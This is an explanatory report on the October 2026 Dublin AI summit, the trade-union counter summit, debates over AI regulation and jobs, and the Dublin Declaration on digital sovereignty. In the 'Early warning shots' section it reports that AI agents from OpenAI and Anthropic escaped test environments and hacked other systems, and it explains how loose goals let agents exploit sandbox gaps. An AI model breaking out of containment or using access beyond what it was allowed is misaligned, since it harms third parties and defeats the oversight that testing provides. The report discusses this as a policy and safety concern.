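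The business category is also broad, from OpenAI to an airline, and these companies do not all want the same rules. For example, a start-up that buys access to an AI model may want its supplier to be strictly regulated, because the supplier can then answer its customers' questions about safety. None of these speakers was there to speak for employees, patients or customers. The two whose job titles mentioned people or work were on the website before any trade unionist was: Francine Katsoudas, Cisco's "Chief People, Policy & Purpose Officer", and Sid Thekkepat, who was responsible at Novartis for "Enterprise AI & Reimagining Work".

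Executives dominate most business conferences, so judging whether Dublin's figure of 82% was unusual would require a comparison with the technology events of other Council presidencies. The count is strong evidence for the narrower point that the programme did not match the government's description of it.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

Alongside the count, Carolan published the more serious charge that Ireland was chairing the governments' talks on the Digital Omnibus while giving speaking slots at its summit to companies that the EU's digital rules govern. The organisers of the CWU's event told her that the government's industrial policy was to "pander to the needs of the tech giants". One of them, John Bohan, said debates about AI were "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests".

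The argument has three steps. First, the chair of the Council has to act for all 27 governments and drafts the texts they discuss. Second, Ireland depends on a few American companies for much of its tax revenue, so it has a reason to keep them content. Third, the summit gave those companies a platform and a day with European officials, while groups that wanted stricter rules had almost no access to either. By this argument, the chair had a conflict of interest because it had a reason to favour one side and then heard mainly from that side, even without proof that Ireland changed any clause.

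The first two steps are well supported. The third is weaker if it means that the summit itself influenced the law. The governments were close to agreeing on the AI-training text before the event, so a speech at the RDS came too late to change it much.

The timing does less to answer a broader version of the charge, about whose views politicians regard as expert. According to Carolan, McGuinness asked the European company leaders on her panel what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. That is a reasonable question for companies, which know which rules are costly or unclear. But the people those rules protect also have views on it, and only the one trade unionist was on the programme to give them. The final law was also still undecided, and officials who would work on it were probably among the guests.

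The critics would have a stronger case if they relied less on the day itself and more on the months of planning, when access to the organisers was unequal. Companies met the organisers at the department's advisory forum, while the human rights commission could not get a reply to its letter.

### The government's reply

Ministers do not seem to have answered the charge directly, but their statements about the summit suggest a reply. The most straightforward part is that the summit was about competitiveness and was never meant to be a hearing on regulation, and companies build most AI systems and decide whether to invest in Ireland. Smyth was open about the government's closeness to industry. In a March statement from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, she spoke of working "in lockstep" with the European Commission and "our industry partners".

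This would be a good answer for a trade event, but the government had presented the summit as more than that. In June the department also said the summit would set out Europe's path to leadership in "human-centric and trustworthy AI", and Smyth said the choice of speakers reflected Ireland's growing status in "policy leadership" as well as investment. Those aims make the list of executives hard to defend, though it would suit a trade event.

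A better reply is that ministers can share a stage with companies without adopting their views. Martin had endorsed the September call for mandatory testing of frontier models, and Virkkunen had said that month that the Commission would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American resistance. In The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026), an interview published five days before the summit, Smyth distanced herself from the American president. These positions show that the government was not simply repeating the companies' wishes on frontier AI, but they are weaker evidence about its approach to the use of personal data.

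Smyth conceded much of what the unions had said about jobs. She told the newspaper she was "cautiously optimistic" about AI but said it would affect people, because in various areas "it won't take as many humans". It is difficult to see why employees had to campaign for five minutes on stage if the minister expected this.

Martin sounded less conciliatory on the day but offered more. He urged critics of AI to focus on the positives, and said that Ireland should embrace its possibilities without "compromising on our core values", according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). He also announced a new forum on AI's effects in the workplace. The forum could be worth far more to the unions than a longer session at the RDS, depending on who sits on it and whether ministers listen to it.

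The wider suspicion continued after the summit. In late November, witnesses from the music industry told a parliamentary committee that people abroad saw Ireland as soft on AI regulation because it relied on technology companies, The Irish Times reported in *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). The witnesses were not neutral, since the music industry has its own dispute with AI developers over the use of recordings for training. James Geoghegan, a member of parliament for Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, called the remarks "fairly charged", but the committee still planned to question the Department of Enterprise about them.

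## The Workers' AI Counter Summit and other alternative events

The CWU held the Workers' AI Counter Summit at its headquarters on North Circular Road in Dublin on 10 and 11 October 2026, the weekend before the government's summit. The union's newest branch, the Digital and Techworker Alliance (DATA), proposed and hosted the event.

Registration was open to the public as well as union members, according to the CWU's circular of 4 September. The branch also invited people to contribute talks, workshops, art, music, poetry and film to the programme. John Bohan, one of the organisers, told Carolan that the result would be "far more representative of the real experiences of AI" than the government's event.

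The Counter Summit's organisers gave the date of the International AI Summit as 16 October, both in the circular and on the event's web page, DATA-CWU's *AI Counter Summit* (2026). The correct date, listed by the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union, is 14 October. The web page still had the error on the morning the Counter Summit opened.

### "Workers Against Slopaganda"

The event's slogan was "Workers Against Slopaganda". The last word combines "slop", a common name for low-quality material made with AI, with "propaganda". The union used it to criticize exaggerated claims about AI from companies and politicians.

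DATA-CWU wrote that the slogan was "not a blanket rejection of technology", and that the branch objected to developing AI for profit regardless of the effect on workers and communities. But it also wanted room for the "refusal" of products that go against society's interests. That goes further than asking employers to consult staff before installing a new system, because it would allow some products to be rejected.

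When the CWU announced the event, Irish Tech News reported that Ian McArdle, the union's deputy general secretary, said it opposed the way employers were using these tools, which he thought enriched billionaires while "disempowering, disciplining and displacing labour". He also said members had told the union that "token representation" at the government's summit would not be enough. The government had not yet added a CWU speaker to its programme. It later offered the union half of a ten-minute session, which was close to the token representation McArdle had described.

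Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin, the union's head of organising, objected to people calling AI "inevitable" because she thought they left out the human decisions behind it and the unequal power of those who make them. This is compatible with her remark to RTÉ in May that "it isn't so much that AI is coming, AI is here". An employer that already uses AI may still have a choice about whether to cut jobs with it, and the union wanted a part in that choice.

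### Collective bargaining and the Covalen dispute

The union's main demand was collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions for a whole workforce. People in Ireland are free to join a union, but the law does not generally require a private employer to negotiate with it. The CWU calls this the "employer veto". Its general secretary, Seán McDonagh, wanted a "radical overhaul" of the system and said workers who are not listened to would "shout loud and be heard".

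The CWU had recently been in dispute with Covalen, an outsourcing firm that provides services to Meta. Covalen's staff include content moderators, who check posts against a platform's rules. In May 2026 the company was proposing 704 redundancies, and CWU members there were about to strike over redundancy payments and the company's refusal to recognise the union. They had already gone on strike the previous December. RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts* reported that the CWU had asked the government to insist that Covalen talk to the union. RTÉ understood that most of the planned redundancies were within an AI project.

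Owen O'Reilly, who worked at Covalen and represented the union there, told RTÉ that the staff had thought the AI system would help them with their work, and "had no clue" that its developers were training it to take over their roles. Some of his colleagues doubted that AI models were accurate enough for the job. O'Reilly was unsure whether there would be human content moderators in the future, and did not expect "much human involvement in time".

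RTÉ found no confirmation that AI was replacing the Covalen workers, directly or indirectly, though it noted that Meta was cutting jobs while investing billions in the technology. Whatever caused the redundancies, O'Reilly's account is strong evidence for the union's main concern, that staff did not know the purpose of the system they were working with and had no agreement requiring anyone to tell them.

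The Irish Examiner opinion article *Irish tech workers at Meta and Covalen can turn to unions*, published the same month, listed some terms unions could demand. Employers would give notice before introducing AI and offer training in how to use it. Workers would have the right to refuse to train their own AI replacements, and those who lost their jobs would get help to retrain. The article also said that AI "in the right hands" could greatly improve work.

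Some of this is achievable in Ireland when an employer is willing, as the Financial Services Union's agreement with Bank of Ireland on retraining and redundancies showed. Outsourced workers have a harder task. Covalen's staff could win recognition from Covalen and still have little influence over Meta, which decides how much moderation work to buy.

### The announced programme

DATA advertised four guest speakers, all of whom were to join a panel called "Organising Against the AI Hype". Three of them were also to speak on their own subjects.

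**Data workers.** Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, was to speak about data workers, whose labour AI systems depend on but whom the public seldom sees. They label images and text, rate a model's answers and remove harmful material. DATA-CWU argued in its announcement that any discussion of AI's future must include these workers' labour and experience. Covalen's moderators were an obvious example in Dublin. They served Meta, which had a place on a panel at the RDS.

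Sonia Fereidooni, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, was to discuss the attempt to unionise Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. She belongs to United Tech and Allied Workers, the British union that led the attempt, and to No Tech for Apartheid, which campaigns against technology companies' contracts with Israel. Her talk was to cover how technology workers can gain a say in the systems they build, which is a broader aim than protecting jobs. DeepMind's staff might also want to bargain over who uses their models and for what.

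Paris Marx, a technology writer who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, was to talk about a forthcoming book, *Hyperscale*. The book covers the data centres behind the growth of the largest technology companies, the resources these centres consume and the communities around them. The government's summit also had an infrastructure theme, but it was based on the view that Europe needed more computing capacity. Marx's subject was who gains from that expansion and who bears the burdens, a practical question in Ireland, where data centres use almost a quarter of metered electricity.

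The fourth panellist, Layla Wade, works for the Balanced Economy Project, which brings together groups that oppose monopolies in technology, finance and energy. Her case against concentrated corporate power differs from European governments' case for digital sovereignty. Those governments worry that Europe depends on foreign suppliers, whereas a campaigner against monopoly would have much the same objection to a European company of Google's size.

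A separate panel of civil-society groups, titled "AI boom, power for whom?", was to discuss fundamental rights and the public's voice in governing AI. One of its speakers was Misa Norigami of SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies. She studies their ownership, finances and supply chains, and had most recently looked at data centres. Carolan also expected Oxfam, the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh and the freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19 to take part in the weekend.

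The Counter Summit had a panel on fundamental rights, which the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission had unsuccessfully asked the government to consider for its own programme. However, it was no more balanced than the government's summit at the RDS. All four guest speakers were critics of the industry, and their panel's title presupposed that there was hype to organise against. This imbalance matters less for a union than for a government, which had promised a broad range of participants and was spending public money. Ní Bhrógáin had said only that the event would show there were "two sides to the AI story", and the union was open about which side it was presenting.

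### What the press reported afterwards

The Irish Times' *Employers use AI to monitor staff* (2026), published on the Monday, gave the fullest account in the Irish press. Participants at the CWU's event said that employers were using AI to monitor staff, and that staff did not share in the technology's benefits. They also heard that some sectors, including the legal profession, were moving to "completely eliminate" many entry-level roles.

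Technology unions elsewhere in Europe had already complained about monitoring. At a conference in Copenhagen in April, they objected to intrusive surveillance, unfair automated dismissals, and management software that increased workloads and made decisions nobody could explain, according to CWU's *European ICT trade unions set strategic course on AI* (2026). Their objections show that the concern is widespread among unions, but not how many Irish employers monitor their staff in this way.

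Better figures on entry-level work come from the technology sector, not from law. Employment in information and communications technology among people under 30 fell by almost a third between 2023 and 2025, according to an Irish government analysis cited in The Star's *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the sector had almost 11% fewer jobs than a year earlier. AI is probably a growing part of the reason, but technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

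The American public radio network NPR also covered the event on 19 October, in a report on *All Things Considered* titled *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI* (Rubin, 2026). Rubin presented the gathering as a group of workers concerned about AI in Irish workplaces and in life generally, in a city that has long been a hub for American technology companies.

The organisers do not appear to have published an attendance figure or any demands that the participants adopted. Without an attendance figure, it is hard to judge Bohan's claim that the event would be more representative than the government's. People who attend a union's weekend conference on "slopaganda" are unlikely to be typical of Irish workers, many of whom may find AI useful. But the government's programme had only one trade unionist in 45 speaking slots, so the Counter Summit was almost certainly at least as representative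 of employees.

### Two other events

The Centre for Digital Ethics planned what it called a "complementary public-interest conversation" alongside the summit, Carolan reported beforehand. This was a gentler approach than that of the CWU, which had set itself up as a counterweight to the government. The Centre was offering to add what it thought the official programme lacked. Its subject was the "human values, institutions and ways of life" that technology ought to serve, rather than what AI can do or how fast companies can introduce it. There seems to be no public account of who spoke or what they concluded.

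On the day of the summit, The Irish Times' *Europe at ‘critical moment’ to regulate AI* (2026) covered a conference on AI ethics and media copyright. Ruadhán Mac Cormaic, the newspaper's editor, said there that large language models had "hoovered up areas of the internet and didn't ask for any permission". There was also a call for the media to be paid fairly for their original work.

The complaint resembles the one privacy groups were making about the Digital Omnibus, since both concern companies that train AI on other people's material without asking. However, a publisher may be content once an AI company pays for a licence, while many people who object to the use of their personal data do not want to sell it at any price.

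### Where the unions differed

Two leaders of the wider union movement spoke about AI within about a week of the Counter Summit, and both were more moderate than its organisers. The Irish Times reported on 12 October that Fórsa's Kevin Callinan, who had complained about the health service's AI strategy, told a conference that workers as well as employers needed to benefit from AI.

Owen Reidy of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions was preparing a warning against "catastrophising", which The Irish Times reported a week later. He feared that talk of mass job losses would get in the way of better jobs. That is plausible, because politicians who believe that AI will abolish most jobs anyway may see little point in rules on monitoring or workloads, and may turn to welfare payments instead.

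But a union that plays down job losses may also leave it too late to negotiate over redundancy terms and retraining. Reidy's caution is easy to defend for the economy as a whole. The Star reported that Bloomberg Economics estimated AI would meaningfully affect 30% of workers in Ireland, compared with 27% in advanced economies generally, and affected workers do not necessarily lose their jobs. His warning would have been less persuasive at Covalen, where the CWU's representative doubted that his own occupation would survive.

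The unions differed less on what workers should get. None wanted to ban AI at work, and all wanted employees to have a say in how employers introduce it. Reidy's concern with job quality resembled that of the technology unions in Copenhagen, which had warned that AI could damage "job quality and trust at work". The CWU differed mainly in that it was willing to refuse some products outright and was hostile to the technology companies.

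Some of this probably comes from the unions' different positions. Fórsa's members work largely in public services, where the state already negotiates with unions. The Irish Times reported that Martin said on 14 October that AI would not cause "displacement" there. Callinan could therefore concentrate on getting his members into discussions that the health service had left them out of. Many of the CWU's technology workers have no such negotiations to join. Martin's new forum on AI in the workplace might give Callinan and Reidy part of what they asked for, but it would not by itself oblige a company like Covalen to bargain with its staff.

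## Inside the RDS on 14 October: what was said

Delegates passed pickets, protesters and two rounds of security and identity checks to get into the RDS. Carolan, who was there for Tech Policy Press, gave the fullest eyewitness account of the morning. Seats surrounded the stage, which reminded her of a panopticon, a prison laid out so that one guard can watch every inmate. The organisers had dimmed the lights and set smoke machines between oversized screens. Early on, dancers performed a *Riverdance*-style routine with flashing lights, live drumming and music by U2 and Stevie Nicks. Carolan thought the routine failed to move the audience, mostly middle-aged policy professionals in muted suits.

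In the exhibition area, Irish and EU officials chatted over coffee with executives and a few journalists, among robots and company tote bags. Many officials attended, so the executives were speaking to people who write and enforce digital rules as well as to possible customers.

Apart from the live stream, the record of the day is patchy, because the press concentrated on the Taoiseach, Virkkunen, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

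### The opening speeches

Micheál Martin opened the summit and left once Virkkunen had finished speaking. His most specific claim that day, which The Irish Times put in its headline, was that AI would not bring about "displacement" in the public service. A government can make that promise more easily than a company can, because it decides how many people it employs. But the workforce could still shrink under that promise if departments dismissed no one and left posts empty when people retired.

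Virkkunen described her vision of Europe as the "AI continent" and pointed to EU investment in infrastructure such as AI factories. The phrase comes from the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025. That plan relied on a scheme to raise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors, including €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. Virkkunen therefore needed some of the companies in the room as investors. She also needed some as suppliers, because gigafactories run on advanced processors. The leading designers of these processors, Nvidia and AMD, are American, and both were on the programme.

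Virkkunen ended with "Digging", in which the Irish Nobel laureate Seamus Heaney compares his pen to the spades of his father and grandfather. She said that every generation needs its tools, and that ours will be AI. Carolan remarked that this left out the poem's darker themes, including the pen that rests "snug as a gun" in the poet's hand. The comparison also has a more practical weakness, because a farmer usually owns his spade, while many European companies rent their AI from an American supplier. Digital sovereignty is supposed to reduce that dependence.

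Niamh Smyth said a country has to invest in skills, innovation, infrastructure and adoption before it can benefit from AI, and that governments had "an essential role" in putting these in place, according to Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an ‘AI-ready nation’* (2026). She called this building an "AI ready nation".

Smyth also wanted "responsible and human-centric AI", so that people and businesses could benefit from it without "needing to worry" about safety or harm. The day before, she had told the Anglo Celt that human oversight would remain "incredibly important" and that people had to be able to trust the regulations. Few technologies are so safe that people don't need to worry at all, and two of the companies on the summit's programme had recently given people good reason to worry.

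### Brad Smith's case for regulation

Brad Smith of Microsoft, the morning's keynote speaker, had argued in the press for stricter rules over the previous two days. On 12 October he said AI faced fewer safety rules than milk or washing machines. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* that Smith wanted global regulation, with an emergency brake for AI developers and incident reporting.

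The next day Smith told reporters in Dublin that industry and governments must "act with urgency". He said AI needed "real and effective safety standards", that the public had to have confidence in them, and that companies obviously needed to "step up and do more". Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) carried these remarks, which AFP reported. After the summit, The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026) again reported his view that the industry must be regulated to keep people safe.

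The brake is a broader form of an old idea of Smith's. In *Governing AI*, a 2023 policy paper, Microsoft proposed "safety brakes" that would let an operator shut down AI controlling critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. A brake for developers would presumably halt the training or release of a dangerous model. Who would be allowed to use it is a harder question. A company that controls its own brake has a commercial reason not to use it, especially if its competitors carry on.

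Much of what Smith wanted was already law in the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. This is a kind of brake, but it may come too late if a model does damage before its release. The comparison with milk therefore fits the EU less well than it fits countries without such a law.

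For this audience, the most significant word in Smith's proposal was "global". Rules like the EU's would change more in the United States than in the EU, because the White House preferred voluntary agreements with companies. Smith, the president of one of the largest American technology companies, was asking for more than voluntary agreements.

Microsoft has commercial reasons to want such rules. It sells AI to businesses that may not buy it if they don't trust it, and common standards would save it from having to meet different ones in each country. It can also pay for compliance more easily than a start-up can. These interests don't make the proposal bad, but officials should look at the details of any standard the company helps to write.

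Smith also called Ireland "well-positioned for future of AI" in the Irish Times podcast *Microsoft president Brad Smith*. Microsoft has invested so much in Ireland that he could hardly have said otherwise, so the remark is weak evidence about the country's prospects.

### "Early warning shots"

The day's starkest warning came from a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He described recent incidents as "early warning shots" of AI's potential for harm, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). He was most likely Shane Legg, since reporters normally call co-founder Demis Hassabis the company's chief executive, and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, left years ago.

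The incidents were almost certainly the security incidents that occurred during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. AFP reported on the eve of the summit that concern about AI safety had soared in recent months after these incidents. The leaders' statement that Martin endorsed in September had referred to the same kind of behaviour.

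Developers usually test how well an agent can hack by giving it targets inside a closed-off computer network. If the network has a gap, an agent searching for any way to finish its task may find the gap and reach somebody else's machines. This can happen without the agent wanting to escape, if it is skilled enough and its developers specified its goal too loosely.

People who work on AI safety often use "warning shot" to mean an event serious enough to alert people to a danger but not so serious that it is too late to act. Calling the incidents "early" implies that worse ones may follow as models improve, which is reasonable because more capable agents will find gaps that today's agents miss. The closed tests were supposed to contain the danger and did not, although it is somewhat reassuring that they revealed what the models could do before most people had access to them.

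The DeepMind co-founder was talking about competitors' models, which is easier than talking about his own company's. But his company builds the same kind of agents and would have to follow any resulting rules, so he had little to gain by exaggerating.

Virkkunen also raised the incidents. The Irish Times reported her view that hacking and "so-called rogue AI" undermine trust in the technology. The co-founder was worried about harm, while her remark was about whether people would be willing to use AI. The Irish government also treated that willingness as the main reason for safeguards. The two concerns can lead to different policies, because a company can win back trust with better publicity without making the security improvements needed to stop the next agent from getting out.

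By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Virkkunen shared the Dublin programme with both companies while her own institution was questioning them. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

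The Next Web noted that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer has plainly reached the real world, but its developer never meant to test it there, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules are weakest at the stage when these incidents happened, and Smith's call for a brake on developers looks more useful.

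### What European companies wanted from regulation

Mairead McGuinness asked the European company leaders on her panel what kind of regulation Europe should pursue, but Carolan reported none of their answers. The panel included leaders from the engineering group Siemens, the online fashion retailer Zalando and the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson.

All three companies had complained about EU digital rules before:

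- Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, called in 2025 for a fundamental revision of the EU's AI rules and described the Data Act as "toxic" for new digital businesses.
- Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, signed an open letter in 2024 with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and others. It said that inconsistent decisions about which data companies could use to train AI were holding Europe back.
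- Zalando went to court to contest its classification as a "very large online platform", which brings extra duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. It lost in September 2025.

The three companies had different complaints. Siemens, which sells machines and software to factories, mainly objected that several laws cover the same product. Ericsson wanted clear permission to use data, which was close to what the governments were about to approve in the data bill. Zalando objected to being in the same category as much larger American platforms. A commissioner could agree with Siemens about overlapping laws without weakening any protection, but the request in the Ericsson letter affects the people whose data the companies would use.

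The panel probably also wanted something different from Smith. He asked for new safety rules for the developers of powerful models, while the European companies, which mostly buy or adapt such models, had been asking for relief from existing rules. The two requests are compatible, and granting both would shift more of the regulatory burden from the companies that use AI to those that build it. That would suit European industry, since most of the leading developers are American.

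The commissioners' side of this exchange is less clear. Michael McGrath was on the speaker list, but the press did not report anything he may have said about regulation that day. Virkkunen's remarks suggest a rough answer. She offered companies computing power and investment, but she treated safety as a condition for public trust, so she was unlikely to sacrifice it for growth. McGrath took a similar position in November, promising less duplication without lower standards.

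### OpenAI, Stripe and Qualcomm

In September the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union listed Sarah Friar of OpenAI, Eileen O'Mara of Stripe and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm among the speakers. No publication seems to have reported in detail what they argued in Dublin.

Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer, which made her a natural choice for a conference about investment but a less obvious one to explain how an agent got out of a test. O'Mara is vice chair of Stripe, a payments company with an interest in whether people will let AI agents buy things for them. Amon is chief executive of Qualcomm, best known for its mobile phone chips, and has long argued for running more AI on people's own devices. That would have been useful to discuss in Ireland, because work done on a phone does not need a data centre.

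### The session on work

The press barely covered the ten-minute session that the CWU shared with Technology Ireland, and there seems to be no published summary of what either speaker said.

The views on jobs that did make headlines came from Martin and Smith. Smith thought AI might take 25 years to have its full effect on the labour market. His estimate has some historical support. American factories took about four decades to reorganise around electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods before the new machines paid off.

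But a long transition can still hurt some people badly at the start. Employment among under-30s in Ireland's technology sector had already fallen sharply since 2023, even if AI was only part of the cause. A graduate who cannot find a first job this year gains little from knowing that the whole process will take until the 2050s. The forecast also suits a company that sells AI, because it makes redundancies seem less pressing.

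## The Dublin Declaration and the government's other announcements

Around the summit, the Irish government launched a declaration on AI for European governments to sign, a national programme for start-ups, and a cabinet committee on AI. The Dublin Declaration was the most prominent of these. Kitson (2026), in *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*, a podcast page on TechCentral.ie, predicted that people would remember the summit only for the declaration.

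### What the signatories promised

The declaration has six points of agreement, according to Kitson. The launch announcement, which Carolan quoted, called it a "shared vision for advancing trusted, safe and sovereign AI across Europe".

Trust and safety were familiar subjects. In 2019 an expert group working for the European Commission defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and technically robust, and listed requirements such as human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination. The AI Act later turned much of that list into legal duties for high-risk systems, and it also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A government's promise of trustworthy and safe AI is therefore mostly a commitment to support a law it already has to apply.

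Sovereignty was newer, because no EU law obliges governments in general to depend less on foreign technology. It had its own section in the declaration, which was the part that attracted criticism. The signatories pledged to "reduce critical dependencies". They also promised to help organisations in Europe keep "effective control" of their data, their knowledge and what they use AI to do, as Marie Boran reported in the TechCentral.ie column published under Kitson's byline.

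The second pledge is broad. For example, a hospital that rents an American model to help read scans controls its data if it decides who can see patients' records. It controls its knowledge only if the supplier cannot use the radiologists' corrections to improve a product for other hospitals. It controls the capability only if it could keep reading scans this way after the supplier raised the price or withdrew the model. Many European organisations that use AI would struggle to meet the last condition.

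Neither pledge includes a date, a sum of money or a way to measure progress. Any reduction in any important dependency would satisfy the first. Governments have written firmer declarations without making them legally binding. In the Tallinn Declaration of 2017, for example, European ministers listed steps to improve online public services and gave themselves five years to take them. The Dublin signatories could have promised to publish how much of their cloud spending goes to providers from outside the EU, which would have cost little and given the public a number to check.

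### Who signed

Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, signed for Ireland. Boran reported that Italy and Spain were missing from the signature pages and that the declaration does not explain why. Most other EU governments seem to have signed, since Boran would probably have mentioned France or Germany if either had been absent.

Neither Italy nor Spain appears to have publicly explained why it didn't sign, or to have signed since. They have the EU's third- and fourth-largest economies, and both host AI factories, so a plan for European computing capacity depends on them more than on most of the countries that signed.

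Their absence may not mean that they disagreed. A minister may have missed the meeting, or a government may have needed more time to approve the text. A year earlier, Denmark, then holding the Council presidency, collected signatures for the Jutland Declaration on protecting children online. Belgium and Estonia did not sign, and Estonia said openly that it preferred education and enforcement of existing rules to age limits. The absent governments' silence over Dublin makes a practical explanation somewhat more likely, because a government that objects on principle usually wants people to know.

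### What a declaration can do

The Dublin Declaration is a political promise by ministers. It did not go through the procedure for making EU law, so nobody can sue a government for ignoring it, and the Commission cannot fine one that does. It also leaves companies' duties unchanged.

The Irish constitution requires the government to lay international agreements before the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, and to get the Dáil's approval for most agreements that cost public money. A non-binding declaration requires neither step, which is one reason ministers can prepare one in time for a conference.

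Declarations can still have some effect, because officials quote them when drafting later texts and opposition politicians can hold ministers to them. An Irish member of parliament could now ask Smyth which critical dependencies the government has identified and what it has done about each. But Lithuania, which takes over the Council presidency in January 2027, has no duty to follow up the Dublin text. Without a deadline or a reporting system, the signatories will probably move on to the next declaration. They had already begun to do so when France launched its Paris Call on AI safety in November.

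### Sovereignty without a definition

Boran complained that the declaration does not define sovereignty or identify the country on which Europe depends, which she took to be the United States.

The missing definition matters because governments already use the word for policies as different as subsidies and simpler rules. Supporters of either could sign a promise to reduce dependencies without changing their policies.

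In October 2025 the Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases, which provided a workable definition. It scores cloud providers on eight objectives, including who owns them, which countries' laws they must obey and where their components come from. The weight of each objective is debatable, but the scores let buyers compare providers. The Dublin signatories could have adopted that framework or explained why they preferred something else.

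The second complaint is weaker. Diplomats seldom name a friendly country as a problem in a public text. Naming only the United States would also have been incomplete. American companies dominate cloud services and the leading AI models, but a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, and Europe buys many of its raw materials from China.

Boran's complaint is stronger in Ireland's case. She pointed out that American companies already ran a large share of Irish data-centre capacity, and that Amazon Web Services had won permission early in 2026 for three more data centres at Cruiserath in north Dublin. To talk frankly about dependence, the Irish government would have had to start with the American companies it hosts.

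### The CLOUD Act example

Boran used the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that covers data American providers hold abroad, to show what sovereignty could mean in practice. She wrote that a server in north Dublin is "no less within Washington's reach" because of its location.

The CLOUD Act stems partly from a dispute over data held in Dublin. In 2013 American prosecutors in a drugs case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company kept in a data centre there. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not extend to Ireland, and an appeal court agreed in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. A month later Congress passed the act, which settled the question in the prosecutors' favour.

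Brad Smith helped lead Microsoft's legal fight. At the RDS, Smyth signed a pledge to help Europeans keep control of their data and then introduced Smith's keynote speech. Boran saw this as a clear illustration of Ireland's divided position. She didn't mention that few people in the building knew more than Smith about the limits of storing data in Dublin, which strengthens her point. Microsoft had supported the CLOUD Act once Congress proposed it, because the company preferred clear rules to years of litigation.

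American police and prosecutors normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages, for which they must show why they expect to find evidence of a crime. They cannot use the Act to browse through everything on a server. American intelligence agencies have had broader powers under a separate surveillance law, and these worried European judges more. In 2020, in a case that grew out of a complaint by Max Schrems, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, largely because of those powers.

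The EU's GDPR, however, does not recognise a foreign court's order to transfer personal data unless an international agreement supports it, such as a treaty on legal assistance between police forces. American law can therefore require an American provider with a server in Dublin to hand over data that European law forbids it to transfer. The provider can ask an American judge to withdraw the order, but the judge may refuse. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

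Customers can protect themselves to some extent by encrypting their files and keeping the keys, so that their provider can hand over only unreadable data. This works well for storage but is harder with AI, because a model usually needs the unencrypted text of a document to summarise it, and whoever runs the model can generally see that text too. Companies that move from storing files in the cloud to having AI work on them therefore lose some of the protection of encryption.

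Buying from a European company helps more, but it doesn't fully solve the problem either. American courts can claim authority over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, as many of Europe's largest technology companies do. The safest provider would have no American owner and little American business. Few such providers can offer the most capable AI models, so a rule requiring them would leave many European users with weaker tools. That might be justified for a ministry's security files, but it wouldn't be for a supermarket's sales forecasts.

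### The case for open sovereignty

The Irish government had already answered this kind of criticism. Smyth signed an earlier declaration for Ireland on 18 November 2025, when ministers met in Berlin for a summit on digital sovereignty. She said Europe must pursue sovereignty "in an open manner" and stay open to "the trusted partners who have been part of our success for decades", according to TechCentral.ie's *Ireland signs EU digital sovereignty declaration* (2025). An Irish minister would almost certainly count the American technology companies among those partners.

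She argued, partly on commercial grounds, that openness would help European companies export future technologies outside the EU. If Europe shut out American suppliers, the United States could do the same to European ones, and a small exporting country would have a lot to lose.

The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) contains the definition of sovereignty that Boran could not find in the Dublin text. It describes sovereignty as the ability of member states to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies, and the ability of people, businesses and institutions to make their own decisions about digital systems "without undue reliance on external actors". It rejects protectionism and calls self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable".

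On this view, an Irish company that rents computing power from Amazon is not worryingly dependent as long as it could move elsewhere at a reasonable cost, so policy should make moving easier through common technical standards and fair competition. The EU has done some of this through the Data Act, which from January 2027 bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch to a competitor.

Besides supporting open markets, the Berlin signatories wanted Europe's most sensitive data to have "effective protection" from undue outside interference and from laws made outside Europe, which could describe the CLOUD Act. They also said that governments could use public purchasing to increase the market share of EU suppliers. When it announced Ireland's signature, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment accurately described one half of the text, stressing open markets and decisions based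 on "concrete risk assessment".

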